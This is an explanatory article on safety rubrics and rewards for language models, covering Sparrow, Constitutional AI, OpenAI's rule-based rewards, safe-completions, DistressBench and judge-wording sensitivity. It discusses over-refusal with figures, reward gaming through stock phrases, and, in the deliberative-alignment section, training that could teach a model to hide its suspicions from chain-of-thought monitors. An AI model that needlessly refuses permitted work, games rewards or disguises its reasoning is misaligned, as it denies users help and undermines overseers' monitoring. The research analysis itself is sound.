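All these curves still depend on language models, so before release, experts should compare some answers from the chosen and original models blind. They should also read a few dozen of the highest-scoring answers from early and late in training side by side, because a stock phrase that looks harmless in one answer is much easier to notice when it appears in all of them.

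## Rubrics for refusals and other safety behaviour

Models gamed the medical rubrics mostly by adding content, whereas a safety rubric often has to reward leaving content out, without teaching the model to refuse everything. A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" will never explain how to build a bomb, but it will also refuse to tell a programmer how to kill (stop) a Python process. Researchers call refusing harmless requests like this over-refusal.

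### Sparrow's rules and Constitutional AI

Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind described in 2022, had a list of rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human. People tried to make it break a particular rule in conversation and recorded whether it did. A reward model trained on these records estimated, separately for each rule, whether a reply broke it. Collecting the records took a lot of human work, and Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, put the number of annotated conversations at more than 14,000.

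Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published later the same year, used a model's judgements of harm instead of people's. The model first learned to criticize and rewrite its own answers in the light of written principles. The reward for reinforcement learning then came from comparisons:

1. The model writes two answers to a request.
2. A program draws one principle at random from the constitution.
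3. A model picks the answer that fits the principle better.
4. A reward model learns from many such choices and scores answers during training.

The principle is explicit, but the judge still gives an overall verdict. Suppose the principle is to choose the less harmful response, and both responses refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but one also lectures the user about their morals. The judge has to decide for itself whether the lecture counts as harm. Mu and colleagues object that such general principles leave the judge too much discretion when a company has a detailed policy on what to refuse and in what style.

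### Propositions about a reply

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI start from a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns one of three types of reply to each category. Their example policy covers only erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The table simplifies what they wanted from each type of reply.

| Type of reply | Example of a request | Wanted | Unwanted |
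|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Instructions for a bomb | A short apology and a clear refusal, with nothing added | Judgement, insults, mentions of a policy |
| Soft refusal | A suicidal user asks for a method | An apology that acknowledges the user's feelings, and gentle encouragement to seek professional help | Judgement, lists of resources, urgent commands |
| Compliance | The best way to steal a base in baseball | A complete and accurate answer | Mentions of a policy, claims to have feelings |

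To check replies, the researchers wrote 21 yes-or-no statements, called propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A grader model reads the reply and one proposition, and the method uses the probability that the grader answers "yes". The researchers tuned the grader's prompts on 518 replies they had labelled by hand. The largest grader was right 94% of the time on these replies, while one trained with about 0.5% as much computing power was right 75% of the time.

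Almost all the propositions are about how the model replies. Only one, "responds with content that is unsafe", covers harm, and the grader needs the content policy to determine what counts as unsafe. The method therefore replaced a broad judgement about how to refuse with narrow ones, but kept a fairly broad judgement about what is dangerous. The grader was 97% accurate on the proposition about unsafe content and 83% accurate on whether a reply fully answered the request.

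The propositions then determine how likely a reply is to belong to each of five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, or containing forbidden content. The total reward adds these results to the score of an ordinary reward model, which in the main experiments had learned only from judgements of helpfulness:

total reward = reward model's score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Each φᵢ is the probability of a proposition or a class, and wᵢ is its weight. A hard refusal uses 15 propositions and the five classes, so it has 20 weights.

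### One refusal step by step

Suppose a user asks how to make a bomb, and the model replies, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." The grader gives a probability of 0.95 that the reply contains an apology, 0.98 that it clearly refuses, and 0.97 that it adds nothing else. If the grader gives each of the listed faults a probability of zero, the probability that the reply is ideal is the product of the first three, or about 0.90. The remaining 0.10 goes to the class with flaws in style.

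Mu and colleagues do not report their fitted weights, but they also tested weights chosen by hand. These gave 1 to an ideal reply, 1/3 to one with flaws in style, −1/3 to an unacceptable one, and −1 to one with forbidden content. With these weights, the short refusal's rule score is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 1/3 = 0.93. The table compares it with two other replies. The reward model's scores and the probabilities behind the rule scores are invented.

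| Reply | Reward model | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.43 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.9 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Instructions for a bomb | 1.2 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The reward model had learned to reward only helpfulness, so on its own it would have taught the model to give the instructions. With the rules added, the short refusal ranks first.

In the main method, a program fits the weights. A model writes four replies to each training request, including an ideal one and others with known faults, so the correct order follows from the policy. For each pair of replies in which one should rank higher, the program calculates

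loss = max(0, 1 + total of the worse reply − total of the better reply)

The loss is zero only if the better reply leads by at least 1. In the example, the short refusal leads the lecture by only 0.73, for a loss of 0.27, and the lecture leads the instructions by 0.50, for a loss of 0.50. Doubling the weights would change the totals to 2.37, 0.50 and −0.80, and all the losses would be zero. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 requests per type of reply were enough. The hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal than the fitted ones.

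Some newer work uses coarser criteria. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), a judge decides only whether a reply to a harmless request is a refusal. The paper also has a five-level severity scale, on which a plain refusal is a 3. Scolding the user, blocking related safe requests and ending the conversation are each a 5. The judge must choose the highest level that applies, so a refusal with one scolding sentence can get the same grade as a complete shutdown. Scoring separate propositions would distinguish the two.

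### Safety and over-refusal compared with human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model: one trained only to be helpful, one also trained on human ratings of safety, and one trained using the rules. Members of the research team labelled replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
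|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a low value in either column lowers it. The model trained with rules scored highest, but F1 gives equal weight to unsafe replies and needless refusals. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, an automatic moderation system flagged 4.1% of replies from the model trained with rules, 1.0% from the one trained on human ratings, and 26.3% from the one trained only to be helpful. A developer who considers an unsafe reply much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the model trained on human ratings.

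The weakness of the human-feedback model may also come more from its data than from human judgement. Its first version refused every safe request in the test. The annotators had collected too few examples of wrong refusals, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers added stock refusals as bad examples and retrained the model, and the table shows this corrected version. More balanced data might have improved it further. The two approaches can also work together. In a medium-sized model, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human ratings reduced over-refusals by 16%.

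### Policies that the model learns

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, teaches a model the text of the safety policy, whereas rule-based rewards train it to follow the policy without showing it the text. A model first answers requests with the relevant policy in its prompt, reasoning about how the policy applies. A judge that also has the policy selects the good examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model to imitate the reasoning and the answers, so it learns to recall the policy when needed. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge with access to the policy supplies the reward.

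Shan and Shao group this method with Constitutional AI because both apply fixed principles to all requests instead of using criteria written for each one. A safety policy is much more detailed than a principle about choosing the less harmful answer, but the judge still has to work out which parts matter and how they combine.

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and developers have to decide whether the grader should see it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that a request is probably for a weapon, and then helps anyway. A grader that reads this would lower the reward. Training could then teach the model to refuse, or to help without writing down its suspicion. Either change would raise the reward, but the second would make the model harder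 to monitor through its reasoning.

Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader removes the direct incentive to disguise it, but the grader then cannot penalize a harmless answer that the model reached for a bad reason. The protection is also incomplete because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training on one can change the other.

OpenAI's safe-completions, from August 2025, changed what the reward measures. Training on hard refusals and compliance requires a decision about each request, but many requests have both innocent and harmful uses. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may be a careful parent or a poisoner. Safe-completion training therefore grades the reply, with a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

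reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply that names the products to keep apart could score 0.8 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.8. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1, and a recipe for poison gas 1.0 × 0.1, which is also 0.1. Because the scores are multiplied, the reward falls in proportion to the safety score, and no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score near zero. The judge gives two broad grades, whereas Mu and colleagues used about twenty narrow probabilities, so safety criteria have not steadily become narrower over time. For requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, it would be hard to list in advance everything that a safe and useful reply should contain.

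### Crisis support in DistressBench

Narrow criteria have become more common in safety evaluation. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that recent model cards and technical reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use HealthBench as the core of their health testing. It uses a subset of 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. For *DistressBench* (2026), Rein, Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new conversations for the most serious cases. Scale AI also published several of the other rubric studies.

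Their benchmark has 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm in 23 categories, such as suicide planning, psychosis and grief. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote all the user messages. For most conversations, a Gemini model drafted the criteria from their notes, and the clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added many of their own. The final rubrics have 6,901 yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 20. Three model judges vote on each criterion. Agreement (kappa) was 0.73 between their majority verdict and individual clinicians, and 0.64 between clinicians.

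A refusal is rarely a good reply in these conversations, because the user needs support. The best of 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4% of the weighted points, and the median model earned 71.4%. Reference replies by clinicians earned 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the rubric. The table gives the percentage of weighted points for each group of criteria, with the best model chosen separately in each row.

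| Criteria | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't moralize | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| Contains nothing harmful | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Shows compassion | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Recognizes the distress | 82.5 | 93.3 |
| Points to suitable help | 70.3 | 86.6 |
| Gives steps that reduce the distress | 46.0 | 74.6 |
| Says that it isn't a clinician | 8.3 | 84.6 |

Models did well at avoiding faults but much worse at taking useful action. In conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one criterion about getting help 35.3% of the time. However, in a sample of 200 such conversations, the model offered some route to human help in 94.5%, though often a general one when the clinicians had wanted a particular service.

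The last row of the table partly reflects how the researchers built the rubrics. The prompt for the Gemini model required every draft to include a criterion about disclaimers, even if the conversation didn't call for one. The clinicians kept most of these criteria but gave them only about 5% of the total weight. Removing them raised most scores a little and didn't change the ranking.

Length is a bigger problem for the ranking. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 for the typical model. A statistical correction for length moved it from first place to seventh. Rein and colleagues think the correction goes too far, since a safety plan takes up space. But a person in crisis may not read 747 words, and none of the seven groups of criteria covers brevity.

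There is little evidence that clinicians would prefer the replies with higher scores. By the clinicians' own count, the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for the others. Clinicians could apply the criteria fairly consistently, but they hardly agreed with one another on which replies to send, with a kappa of about 0.05.

DistressBench gives empty replies zero points, whereas a test that only looks for harmful content would pass them. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked it. The filter acted on 34.2% of attempts with escalating, agitated users but 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

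### A hotline that one rubric rewards and another penalizes

Mu and colleagues also include example replies to a user who asks how to kill himself. They mark one as "less good" because it gives the number of an American suicide hotline, which is useless to people in other countries. Their ideal reply recommends professional help without naming a service. In a sample rubric by Rein and colleagues, naming the American hotline 988 has a weight of 18 out of a possible 20.

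Both choices are defensible, because OpenAI was writing for users around the world, while DistressBench assumes that the user is in the United States. The two rubrics also differ on practical advice, with the OpenAI rules favoring a soft refusal that doesn't prescribe solutions. DistressBench rewards concrete steps that reduce distress, so a model that followed the OpenAI rules perfectly would lose many points on it.

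Rein and colleagues found a similar disagreement between clinicians and models. They showed each model one of its own replies that had failed a criterion and a clinician's reply that met it, and asked which was better. They then revealed the criterion and asked which reply met it. For criteria that carried 85% of the lost weight, the models correctly identified the clinician's reply as meeting the criterion but had not preferred it. The models may have a worse sense than clinicians of what a person in crisis needs, or some of the criteria may be wrong. The test doesn't show which explanation is right, but clinicians can use it to see which criteria are in dispute.

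### Verdicts that change with the wording

The same written criterion can produce different grades depending on how the judge reads it. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, twelve versions of a prompt with the same definition of harm. The judge graded six models' replies to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a test of whether models help with harmful tasks. The table shows the percentage of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge called harmful under six of the prompts, all of which described the judge as an expert.

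| Procedure | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the reply into claims | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Judges the reply as a whole | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 |

Changing the wording could matter more than changing the procedure. Across the twelve prompts, DeepSeek's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. DeepSeek always ranked as the least safe model, but models with similar rates often changed places. The experiment has no human labels, so it doesn't show which wording is right.

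Most of the instability came from the 100 requests about copyright. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points depending on the wording, because it is debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and the range for chemical and biological weapons was 4.3 points.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) separates the effect of changing a safety policy's wording from the effect of changing its meaning. The judges read the policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then called the actions safe or unsafe. The researchers reworded the policy, and three annotators had to agree that the meaning was the same. They also wrote strict and lenient versions, which changed the meaning. Judges sometimes contradict themselves even on identical prompts, so the researchers subtracted this baseline inconsistency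 from the effect of rewording.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ on identical prompts | Extra changes from rewording | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that judges respond to real changes and to mere rewording with "comparable strength". A lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as rewording did, and nearly always from unsafe to safe, as it should. Rewording had no effect beyond the baseline on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge. It did affect three of the smaller judges. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front changed an extra 6 to 9% of their verdicts, which could decide a close comparison between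 two agents.

Stable verdicts can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an agent correctly refuses a clearly illegal request, and the judge calls its conduct unsafe every time. The verdict changes to safe only when the policy lists its exceptions first. Weng and colleagues count this change as a consistency failure, although it appears to have corrected a mistaken verdict.

A developer can limit these problems by publishing the exact prompt with the results, and by reporting the range of scores over several wordings, as Zhang suggests. Some ambiguities need a decision about what the standard requires. The clinicians in *DistressBench* agreed least often on criteria for recognizing distress, because the guidelines didn't specify whether a reply must name the danger or may act on it without naming it. Clarifying this in the guidelines would probably help more than adding another judge.

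### General principles and narrow rules

The main objection to narrow rules is that nobody can list every harm in advance. The example policy in *Rule Based Rewards* has no category for dangerous medical advice or for encouraging a user's delusions. The grader might still mark some replies of these kinds as unsafe, but it would be relying on its own judgement, which the rules were supposed to replace. Model-written lists can be worse. Some generated rubrics in *RubricBench* left out the need to refuse.

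A general principle covers harms that its writers didn't foresee, because the judge can apply it to anything. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic researchers tested an extreme version, a constitution that essentially told the model to do what was best for humanity. This was enough to make a large model broadly harmless, but more detailed principles gave better control over particular harms. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude combines general principles with specific ones. Most of it explains values and the reasons for them, and a short list of absolute prohibitions covers a few extreme harms.

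Two judges can read the same general principle differently, and a developer may not find out until the model has learned the wrong reading. Defenders of narrow rules therefore emphasize that people can inspect and correct them. Shan and Shao describe criteria as auditable components of a reward. If a model trained on the OpenAI rules starts to lecture users, a developer can check whether the grader recognizes judgmental language, how much weight that proposition has, and whether the policy treats such language as a fault.

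Corrections are also faster than with human ratings. Some of OpenAI's annotators had favoured replies with the American hotline, and fixing a preference like that usually means relabelling old data or collecting more. If the rule is a proposition, the developer rewrites one grading prompt, tests it on the labelled examples and refits the weights, and the change applies to every reply the grader scores. Users still get the old behaviour until the model goes through reinforcement learning again and the new version is released.
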